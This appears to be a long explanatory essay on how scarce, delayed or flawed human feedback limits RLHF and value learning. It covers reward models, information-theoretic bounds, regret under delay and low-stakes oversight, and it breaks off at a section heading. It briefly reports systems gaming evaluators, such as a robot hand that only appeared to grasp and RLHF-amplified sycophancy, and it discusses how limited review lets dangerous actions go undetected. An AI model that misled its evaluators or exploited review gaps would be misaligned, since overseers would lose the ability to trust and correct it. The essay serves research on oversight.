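# How limited human feedback constrains what fast or highly capable AI systems learn about human values

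## How AI systems learn values from human feedback

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to use people's judgments, choices or behaviour to infer what they want, so that a system can act on it. For language models, the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training then adjusts the system to favour behaviour that the second model scores highly.

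RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which was still being updated in November 2026, treats it as one part of post-training, the long process that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A newer part is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be scored by a program, a rule or a quick real-world outcome. Developers still use human judgment as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers.

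Human feedback is limited because AI systems can act far faster than people can judge their actions, and some of their work is too difficult for those people to judge. How much a system can still learn about what people want depends on the details of the training method.

### Wishes that resist a formula

Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation and action. The learner tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher total reward. In Atari games the on-screen score can serve as the reward, but most of what people want has no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how to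 define "clean" in terms of pixels and joint angles. A crude substitute is easy to write, but a robot rewarded for each object that leaves the table may sweep the plates onto the floor.

RLHF relies on people's ability to recognise a good result, such as a clean table, when they see one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated two assumptions behind the approach: a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They acknowledged exceptions to the second assumption. For example, checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, unless the system also gives an explanation for the evaluator (a person, or a model standing in for one) to assess. Where the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could neither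 demonstrate nor specify. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

A system trained this way learns what certain people approved of. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They acknowledged that they had fitted it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

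### The loop, step by step

The policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule that maps situations to actions. In the 2017 experiments, the policy played a game or moved a simulated robot, and the software cut clips of one to two seconds from the recording. An evaluator watched two clips and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers left the pairs marked impossible to compare out of the data. Training then adjusted a reward model, here a neural network that predicts evaluators' judgments, so that its scores fit all the answers so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model. The changed policy produced new clips to compare, and the cycle repeated, with all of these processes running at the same time.

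The step from "this one is better" to a number relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It takes the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B to be a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives about an 82% chance that the evaluator picks A. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

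Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the model gave A an 82% chance, the penalty is 0.20 when the evaluator picks A and 1.70 when the evaluator picks B. In the second case, the fitting procedure raises B's score and lowers A's. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best explain the choices. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of A from 82% to 79%.

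The reward model is meant to save human time. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and worked between half an hour and five hours per experiment. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

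Language models are trained the same way, with text in place of clips. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers to give the model a starting point, then ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. After the reward model had learned from those rankings, reinforcement learning ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Companies also run this cycle on live products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters, with Bradley-Terry reward models trained on annotators' rankings of which reply was more engaging. The training targeted engagement, which may differ from what users would endorse if asked.

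### Why old judgments go stale

Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Efficient feedback* contrasts learning from human feedback with image recognition, where researchers can label a set of pictures once and train any number of models on it. If people score the answers a question-answering system gives, the scores concern that system's answers. Another system will give different answers, and so will the same system after more training. Users may also react to a system's particular mistakes with questions that no ordinary conversation would contain. For training to continue, Christiano wrote, "we need to continuously provide new feedback", and he thought the expense was an especially hard constraint on efforts to keep AI under control.

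The essay already sketches the remedy: train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and direct human attention to the most informative cases. Christiano also saw a reason to prefer comparisons to absolute scores, because people have to keep recalibrating a scoring scale as a system improves, while "this one is better" keeps its meaning. In a later retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano dates his first post on the topic to 2015 and recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical.

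Christiano and colleagues then tested what happens without new judgments during training. They trained agents on Atari games with 5,500 comparisons, either spread throughout training or all gathered at the start. A program judged each comparison by the true game score, so none of the answers was mistaken. On Pong, the agent with only early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Its reward model had captured part of the goal, and the policy had shifted to behaviour that no comparison covered.

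How much it helps to keep collecting human feedback during training depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers collected labels throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Their software paused the policy's training whenever the labellers fell behind schedule. Continual collection was important for summarising text but not for simpler changes of style, presumably because the policy's outputs could stay close to those the labellers first judged.

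New comparisons also get harder to judge. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, the share of pairs that annotators marked as negligibly different, or were unsure about, rose steeply. A near-tie probably teaches the reward model less than a clear win, so each useful judgment may take more annotation work as the model gets better.

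Developers have to decide how often to collect new feedback from evaluators. According to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doing so too often wastes information in the labels, while doing so too seldom lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. The second mistake risks over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better behaviour. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train until they reach that point, then stop, collect new expert feedback and update the reward model.

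### Budget, delay and quality

Human feedback can be too scarce, too late or too inaccurate. The feedback budget is the number of human judgments available for training. Feedback delay is the time, or the number of further actions, between an action and the moment a judgment of it can change the policy. Feedback quality is how closely a judgment matches what the evaluator would conclude with full information and enough time. Buck Shlegeris made much the same distinction in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a 2024 essay on how people might supervise very capable systems. For a fixed level of quality, labels can be too few (low throughput) or come too late (high latency).

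If an agent performs 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes to judge each one properly, the reviewer can judge only 160 of them, or 1.6%, in an eight-hour day. Reviewing every action would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 people.

Reviewing 160 of a system's 10,000 daily actions, or 1.6%, may be enough if the other 9,840 resemble them. Less than 1% was enough for Christiano and colleagues, because a reward model can generalize from a few judgments to many actions. But if one action in 10,000 is of a kind that people would seriously object to, a random sample of 160 has a 1.6% chance of containing it on any given day, and the reviewer will wait about three months of working days, on average, to see the first case. Until then, the reward model has to predict how people would judge such actions from their judgments of quite different ones.

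If the reviewer checked every action in order instead of sampling, they would reach the last action of the first day after 62 working days, by which time the agent would have taken more than 600,000 further actions. Cutting the review time to 30 seconds per action would raise coverage to 960 actions, or 9.6%, but the reviewer would miss any fault that takes longer than that to notice. Reviewers can therefore trade thoroughness for coverage, up to a point. Shlegeris suggests that the best balance may change. If larger models turn out to learn more from each label, developers might do better with far fewer but much more expensive labels.

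Collecting more feedback does not fix every shortfall, because many evaluators can make the same mistake. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as though it was reaching for it. More evaluators watching the same images would have approved of the same behavior.

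They also give a numerical example in which evaluators always recognise that option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing. Evaluators therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons, even though B is worth more, and collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

Accurate feedback can also come too late. Neither the quality nor the number of labels explains the endless rallies in Pong, because both conditions used 5,500 labels taken from the true score. For behaviour that first appeared late in training, feedback in effect never came. Leike and colleagues pointed out a harder version of this problem. Feedback on a system's behaviour always comes after the fact, and some outcomes, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients, are unacceptable even once. They proposed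 also asking people about hypothetical situations, though they expected convincing ones to be difficult to generate.

### Too little time, or too little understanding

Human feedback can be poor because people do not have enough time to judge an AI system's work, or because they could not judge it however much time they had.

Ye and Benton note that much research on supervising advanced AI deals with outputs too difficult for any human to assess. They focus instead on work that people could supervise if models did not produce so much of it so fast. Shlegeris thinks this second situation is more central. The thread under the essay discusses an everyday case in which an AI system submits a change to a large code base, and a human has to rate it and make sure that it adds no security hole. A competent engineer can do this by reading the relevant code, the tests and the record of what the system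 did, but cannot do it for every change.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions may be so subtle that reviewing them would cost more than the whole project's budget, in which case review may as well be impossible. But on this view, a lot of the risk comes from early systems not much smarter than people. It seems implausible that one of their dangerous actions would go undetected if the developer spent everything it had on inspecting it, but very plausible that it would if the developer spent only what it can afford to spend on each action.

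Some evidence suggests that giving evaluators more time is not enough to make their feedback reliable. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people who checked a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. More expert evaluators might have done better, so the study does not show that people could never detect these errors, but it does show that unlimited time does not guarantee good judgment. Leike and colleagues listed kinds of work that they expected unaided people to fail at evaluating: machine code, a corporate network, the internal activations of a neural network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Unlike the others, the gene release is at least partly a problem of delay, because people may be able to tell a ruined ecosystem from a healthy one, but the damage takes years to appear.

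The survey by Casper and colleagues divides the known weaknesses of RLHF into "tractable" problems, which better practice could fix, and "fundamental" ones, whose full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. The tractable problems include mistakes from haste, boredom or inattention, and the difficulty of keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes. The fundamental problems include tasks too hard for people to evaluate, evaluators whom a system can mislead, and the trade-off between the cost of feedback and its quality. Casper and colleagues call the boundary soft, and some of the survey is out of date. They wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet applied techniques for learning rewards from written feedback to large language models, which Ye and Benton now do. The trade-off between cost and quality still applies, since a reviewer with 480 minutes in the day has to choose between 160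 careful verdicts at three minutes each and 960 quick ones at 30 seconds each.

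## Theory: how much a human judgment can teach

If a reviewer can give either 160 careful verdicts a day or 960 quick ones, comparing how much they teach requires a common unit. Information theory uses the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two options has only two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, however long the options are and however hard the reviewer thinks about them.

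Mistakes lower that figure. If an evaluator picks the better option with probability p, whichever option that is, each verdict carries at most

1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy h measures how unpredictable a coin flip is when heads has probability p. An evaluator who is right 75% of the time conveys about 0.19 bits per verdict, so being wrong a quarter of the time loses about four-fifths of the information. At 55% accuracy, the figure is about 0.007 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

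Suppose the reviewer's careful verdicts are right 95% of the time. A day's 160 careful verdicts then carry at most 114 bits. The 960 quick verdicts carry at most 181 bits if they are right 75% of the time, but only 28 bits if they are right 60% of the time. The two limits are equal when quick verdicts are right about 70% of the time. By this measure, working quickly can provide more information, provided the mistakes it causes are random.

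Either way, the amounts are tiny. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which carry less than 180 bytes of information even counting "equally good" as a third possible answer. Adding a reward model does not raise this limit. It can score the policy millions of times, but it derives every score from the same human judgments and from whatever it had learned before it saw them.

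### How many judgments settle one question

Suppose the developer of a writing assistant wants to know whether users would like it to correct factual mistakes without being asked. Evaluators compare a corrected version of a text with the original. Each judgment is independently right with probability p = 1/2 + e, and the developer goes with the majority of n judgments.

The majority is wrong only if the share of right answers, which should be close to 1/2 + e, falls to 1/2 or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of a shortfall that large to exp(−2ne²). If the developer will accept a chance d of reaching the wrong conclusion, setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of judgments that suffices:

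n = ln(1/d) / (2e²)

For d = 0.01 the formula gives these figures, to the nearest whole number:

| Evaluator is right | e | Bits per judgment | Judgments that suffice | If only 1% of cases are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.45 | 0.71 | 11 | 1,137 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 37 | 3,684 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 230 | 23,026 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.007 | 921 | 92,103 |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a normal approximation puts the last case nearer 540 judgments than 921. But the number needed still grows with the inverse square of the edge over chance, so an edge five times smaller takes 25 times as many judgments to detect. This is because each judgment from a less reliable evaluator carries less information. Thirty-seven judgments at 0.19 bits each and 921 at 0.007 bits each both total roughly seven bits.

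The last column covers a common situation in which only one text in a hundred contains a factual mistake and the developer cannot pick those texts out in advance. Evaluators then have to go through about a hundred texts for each useful judgment, so the requirement rises from 37 judgments to about 3,700, or from 921 to about 92,000. At 160 judgments a day, the smaller total takes 23 working days and the larger takes well over two years.

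This is still the easier case, because it assumes that evaluators can recognise irrelevant texts and the developer can discard those answers. If nobody can tell which answers bear on the question, and the irrelevant ones split evenly, the useful 1% shifts the overall majority by only a hundredth of e. Because the formula squares e, the number of judgments needed rises ten-thousandfold, from 37 to about 368,000.

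*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) treats e as the product of how much better one option really is and how much attention the evaluator gives to the features that make it better. Telling a value difference of δ from one of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, where β is attention, so halving either the attention or the true difference quadruples the number of labels needed. When evaluators split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that few people notice. Standard reward modelling treats the two cases alike, and Xing points out that subtle misbehaviour belongs to the second.

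Real preferences involve many questions at once. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) models the reward as a weighted sum of features of the system's behaviour, with the weights unknown. The more features there are, the wider the range of weights that fits the data. A comparison narrows that range only for features on which the two options differ. Comparing two equally honest replies, for example, gives no information about how much honesty matters. Choosing pairs well therefore reduces the number of judgments needed. But according to Xing's analysis, a well-chosen pair is of little use if evaluators do not look closely enough to see how the options differ.

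Some of the theory is more encouraging. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows only as 1/ε, where ordinary reinforcement learning needs 1/ε². Halving the gap to the best policy therefore takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The result assumes that the data cover the kinds of behaviour the best policy would show, and that all the comparisons come from one true model of people's preferences. It also relies on the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model.

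### Two worlds with the same labels

The calculation for the writing assistant also assumed that evaluators are right more often than wrong. The labels themselves cannot confirm this.

In one possible world, users want their mistakes corrected, and evaluators recognise this and pick the corrected version 75% of the time. In another, users would rather be left alone, but evaluators still pick the corrected version 75% of the time because they see the tidier text and not the writer's annoyance. The difference in evaluators' errors cancels the difference in users' values, so every possible sequence of labels is equally probable in both worlds, and even a million labels would not change the odds between them. Any learning rule that reaches the right conclusion in one world will therefore reach the wrong one in the other when given the same labels.

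An early formal version appears in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which acts on any reward R as p would act on −R. The pair (−p, −R) therefore behaves exactly like (p, R). For example, a skilled chess player who wants to win makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always chooses the worst moves for losing.

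Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring simpler explanations would not lead a learner to the sensible one. Turning p and R into their opposites takes only a little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as complex as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as the theory that a person wants whatever they do. The problem remains even if the learner knows how the person would act in every situation. To choose between explanations, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

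Nobody believes that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, so it is reasonable to assume that they mostly do not. That assumption is enough to rule out the wholesale reversal. It does much less to rule out the local reversals that researchers worry about, where evaluators are generally reliable but lean the wrong way on a particular kind of case.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows, for example, that if raters favour replies that affirm the user's position, the learned reward favours agreement, even in an idealised analysis that ignores finite-sample noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also distinguishes random error from consistent error. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random mislabelling, but if something about the raters' condition raises how often they choose one reply in a pair from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits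 the data perfectly will reproduce the shift. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a system that only observes its user likewise cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

Having the training procedure estimate each expert's reliability helps only up to a point. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust score, which can be negative, so it can reverse a consistently wrong expert's answers and learn from them. But it decides whose answers to reverse by something like majority rule, so when consistently wrong experts outnumber reliable ones, it accepts the wrong experts' answers and reverses those of the reliable experts.

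Consistent differences in attention can distort the learned ranking even when no majority is mistaken. In an example of Xing's, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easier to see. Although every majority is correct, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A, even when fitted to unlimited data of this kind. The model has to give each answer a single score, and it can account for B's large win over C only by raising B's score. Xing also found circular inconsistencies of this kind, beyond what chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

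### What extra evaluators can and cannot fix

A developer might respond by consulting more kinds of evaluator. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how far that can go. Their measure is regret, the total value lost compared with following the best possible policy from the start. For any learning algorithm, they proved, there is a situation in which the expected regret is at least on the order of

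max(√(K/M), ω)

Here K is the number of episodes, in each of which the system acts and receives feedback. M is the number of feedback sources, which may be annotators, experts or other models. Each source compares the system's behaviour with that of a fixed policy once per episode. A source's probability of preferring the system's behaviour may differ from an ideal evaluator's. For each source, ω (omega) is a cap on the sum of these differences over all K episodes.

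With 10,000 episodes, √(K/M) is 100 with one source and 10 with 100 sources. But if each source can be off by an average of two percentage points, ω is 200, and the bound stays at 200 however many sources the developer adds. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so only the proportions matter. If the average error never shrinks, ω grows in proportion to K, and so does the regret. The model also assumes prompt feedback, and delay adds further regret.

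The proof again uses two worlds. The system chooses between two actions, and the worlds differ in which action is better, by ω/K. All the sources answer at random, which keeps their total error within the cap and makes the feedback identical in both worlds. The system can only guess, so on average it is wrong in half of the K episodes and loses ω/2 in total.

Still, handling flawed feedback carefully can greatly reduce regret. Shi and colleagues also built an algorithm that gives less weight to episodes in which its estimates are uncertain, and its regret is on the order of √(K/M) + ω. A standard method that pools all the labels as if they were unbiased can have regret on the order of ω√K. With 10,000 episodes (K), 100 sources (M) and an ω of 10, the first expression is about 20 and the second about 1,000.

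### One verdict for a long task

The judgments discussed so far each concern one short piece of behaviour. When a system works for hours before anyone can say whether it succeeded, the judgment provides far less information per unit of work. Toby Ord made this argument about reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

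Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, a model learns from each token by trying to predict it from existing text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that each new token still supplies about three bits once the model can predict most of what comes next. As a rough check, GPT-4's parameters could store about three bits per token of training data.

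Reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit per episode. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens on a typical competition mathematics problem, and a version from May 2025 wrote about 23,000, so each result gave less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model would write a million tokens, which would give less than one bit per million. Compared with three bits per token, that is 30,000 times less for the mathematics problems and three million times less for the software tasks.

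A pass-or-fail judgment provides a full bit only when the system succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, a pass is expected, so the binary entropy is only 0.08 bits per episode. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it is 0.01 bits. Engineers already use the one-bit figure as a rule of thumb. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a software library for post-training, cites it as a reason reinforcement learning can work with small add-on modules.

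If people judge only finished work, lengthening a task from 10,000 tokens to a million makes their feedback a hundred times rarer per token, just as it does with automatic verdicts. Each verdict also covers a hundred times as many decisions, without showing which ones were good.

Ord treats the figures as ceilings, since a model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits also matter more than others, since whether a task succeeded is nearly always important to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters to anything. Reinforcement learning has plainly worked, but Ord's best guess is that the limited information makes its gains narrow, so models improve deeply on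 what they train on and gain little elsewhere. If so, this is a problem for value learning, because people's values bear on nearly everything a general assistant does.

### What pretraining already supplies

The strongest reason for optimism is that a language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing about honesty, cruelty, promises and embarrassment before any evaluator sees its output. Feedback may only have to select among things the model has already learned, which takes little information. Picking one out of a million candidate sets of values takes 20 bits. With ideally chosen questions, evaluators who are right 75% of the time could in principle supply those 20 bits in a little over 100 judgments.

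*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to arguments like Ord's, argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because the few bits a reward provides concern the goal itself, whereas pretraining provides many bits, mostly about things nobody needs. A language model can therefore improve markedly in as few as ten training steps. The essay concedes that this works only where the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour, and a footnote sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong. That may be a reasonable simplification for checkable tasks, but it leaves out the hardest part of learning values. A model that has read widely has learned both what people want and what they approve of when they are tired, flattered or in a hurry, and labels from hurried evaluators may fit what people approve of in those states better than what they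 want.

Pretraining could help here too. Human writing includes many complaints about flatterers and much advice on spotting them, so a model may begin with something like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. Whether RLHF uses that knowledge or trains against it is an empirical question that we can't settle with the two-worlds argument.

The closest measurements are of skills, not values. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that, given access to a pretrained model, makes it do a task well. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks, which supports the idea of selection. But 151 kilobytes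 is 1.2 million bits, about the most that the million-odd comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 could carry. Shorter programs may exist, so this is an upper limit on the length needed for that performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes.

Two theoretical results from 2026 show where selection should stop helping. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, provided that the prompts come to cover the features that matter as n grows. Without full coverage, no amount of training identifies the true reward exactly, though the policy can still approach the best one as the uncovered part shrinks. They assume that the true reward of every response is available, so n does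 not count human judgments, and fallible labels would presumably make learning harder. In practice, the concern is value questions that arise in one case in a hundred, or in none of the training prompts.

The starting model sets the other limit on what feedback can teach. Wu and colleagues' method uses a penalty that lets it learn from less feedback, but the penalty also keeps the best policy within a fixed factor of the starting model's probabilities. Feedback therefore cannot establish behaviour that was almost absent. If the factor is 150, a response that the starting model gives once in a million tries can become no more common than about once in 6,700.

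Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reached a related conclusion for simplified, linear language models with pass-or-fail rewards. If the starting model produces the correct answer with probability α, the number of scored answers needed grows as 1/α. If the starting model does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A ten-step answer with ten options per step would require on the order of ten billion scored answers. Scoring every step instead of only the final answer reduces this to about a hundred. With human evaluators, however, this reduction depends on whether they can tell a good step from a bad one before they know how the task turns out.

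## Theory: what happens when feedback arrives late

Evaluators can often judge a task better once they know how it turned out, but the system keeps acting while they wait. Online learning theory, the study of systems that learn while they act, offers a way to estimate how much this delay worsens performance, again measured by regret, the loss relative to a reference policy.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) compares a learner with the best single strategy in hindsight. If an assistant gets 9,400 of 10,000 refund decisions right and the best fixed rule would have got 9,500 right, the assistant's regret is the difference, 100.

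Every learner has some regret because it does not know the best rule at the start, so the important measure is how fast regret grows. If it grows as the square root of the number of decisions, it might be 10 after 100 decisions and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per decision falls from 10% to 1%. If it grows in proportion to the number of decisions, the average loss does not fall, and the system's average performance never approaches the reference's.

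### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano used regret to describe conditions under which late correction does little harm. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new judgments and retrain. A writing assistant that sometimes picks a poor synonym is probably in a low-stakes setting, but a system that operates a dam's floodgates is not.

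The formal version has two main quantities. The delay k is a number of decisions: the developer can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k, so k = 1 means immediate feedback. The other quantity, ρ (rho), is the most value that any single decision can lose, counting all its later consequences. Over T decisions, the target is a total regret of

O(ρk√T)

which means at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T. The target is only useful if ρk, roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

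*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this setting to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. Two AI systems debate whether each of the agent's actions was right, a model of a human judge picks the winner, and the developer retrains the agent every k steps. Buhl and colleagues think low stakes are plausible here because the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre.

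### Why retraining can be enough

In a low-stakes setting, the developer does not have to foresee every difficult situation. When a new kind of case appears, the system may handle it badly for a while, but people judge the results and retraining corrects the behaviour. The remaining problem is to find a good objective, one that scores actions so that they are ranked correctly.

To argue for this, Christiano first splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. He scores an action by the value people could expect if the system took it now and acted well from then on. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if the system acted well throughout. Its first action is slightly wrong and lowers the value of the best achievable future to 98. Its second action lowers that to 97. The first action lost 2 and the second lost 1, for a total loss of 3. Because each score includes the action's effect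 on the future, the losses add up to the total in the same way over a million decisions.

A long history of interdependent choices thus becomes a series of separate ones, each with a loss of at most ρ. After each judgment, gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes the policy's settings slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. If the losses are convex, meaning that a plot of loss against settings forms a single bowl, the regret over the series grows only as √T.

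The square root comes from balancing two losses that depend on the size of the changes, s. If the changes are small, the system takes a long time to reach a good policy, which adds a loss proportional to 1/s. Large changes let each judgment affect the policy too much, which adds a loss proportional to sT. The total is smallest when s is about 1/√T, which makes both losses about √T.

Neural networks do not meet the condition, because their loss functions have many local minima. Christiano acknowledged this, but argued heuristically that whatever stops training from finding the best network should limit well-behaved and badly behaved systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best policy that training can find. This argument assumes that good behaviour is not much harder to learn than the alternatives, which Christiano thinks any satisfactory alignment method has to establish anyway.

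The argument also assumes that the developer can score every action by its true effect on everything that follows. Nobody can do this, since the best action may depend on facts that come to light only years later. Christiano therefore aimed only for the system to do as well in expectation as a well-behaved one, given what people can know at the time. This is a reasonable standard for the system, but the quality of the scores still depends entirely on the evaluators.

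### Why delay sometimes multiplies regret

Christiano worked through the argument only for k = 1 and expected longer delays to behave similarly. According to Joulani and colleagues, delay multiplies regret in "adversarial" problems, where rewards may change in any way from one decision to the next, including the worst way for the learner. It only adds to regret in "stochastic" problems, where each option's results vary by chance around a fixed average.

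Suppose the refund assistant can send either of two letters, and customers on average prefer one of them. If their preferences stay the same, a late reaction is as informative about a letter as a prompt one, so an ordinary learning algorithm can process reactions as they arrive, as though there were no delay. The delay adds mistakes only through the letters the assistant sends while it waits. If it sends k letters in that time, it sends at most about k additional copies of the worse letter over the whole deployment. With a one-day delay, that is at most about one day's worth of letters.

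In an adversarial problem, a late reaction may describe conditions that no longer hold. One solution is to run k copies of the learner in turn. If the system makes 100 decisions a day and feedback takes a day, the first copy makes the first decision of each day, the second copy makes the second, and so on. Every copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each one faces T/k decisions without delay and has a regret of about √(T/k), so together they have

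k × √(T/k) = √(kT)

With immediate feedback the regret would be √T, so the delay multiplies it by √k, which is 10 when k is 100 and 100 when k is 10,000.

In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate. If the world changes once every k decisions, the first feedback on the new conditions arrives when they are about to change again. The system in effect makes T/k decisions blind, each with k times the usual stakes, which again gives √(kT).

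*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) shows that developers can reach the same rate with a single learner instead of k copies of a model. The analysis splits the learner's regret into a learning term and a drift term. At any moment the policy lacks about k corrections. If each correction changes it by s, the policy is up to ks away from where prompt feedback would have put it. Over T decisions, drift adds about ksT to the regret, while slow learning still adds 1/s. Choosing s to balance the two terms again makes each about √(kT), and requires smaller changes than prompt feedback would.

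The proof that no method can do better applies when the learner finds out how every option would have performed. People usually judge only what the system actually did, and Joulani and colleagues had no matching proof for that case. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat milder effect of delay in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*. When the learner chooses from a finite set of policies, a fixed delay of k decisions adds a term of order √(kT) to the regret, which already has a term of order √(KT) for K possible actions. With 100 possible actions, a delay of 100 decisions roughly doubles the regret instead of multiplying it by ten.

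Real deployments probably fall between the two kinds of problem. People's values may change slowly, which favours the stochastic result. But users change their requests in response to the system's mistakes, and some look for weaknesses, so the cases the system faces may change quickly and in unhelpful ways.

### What speed does

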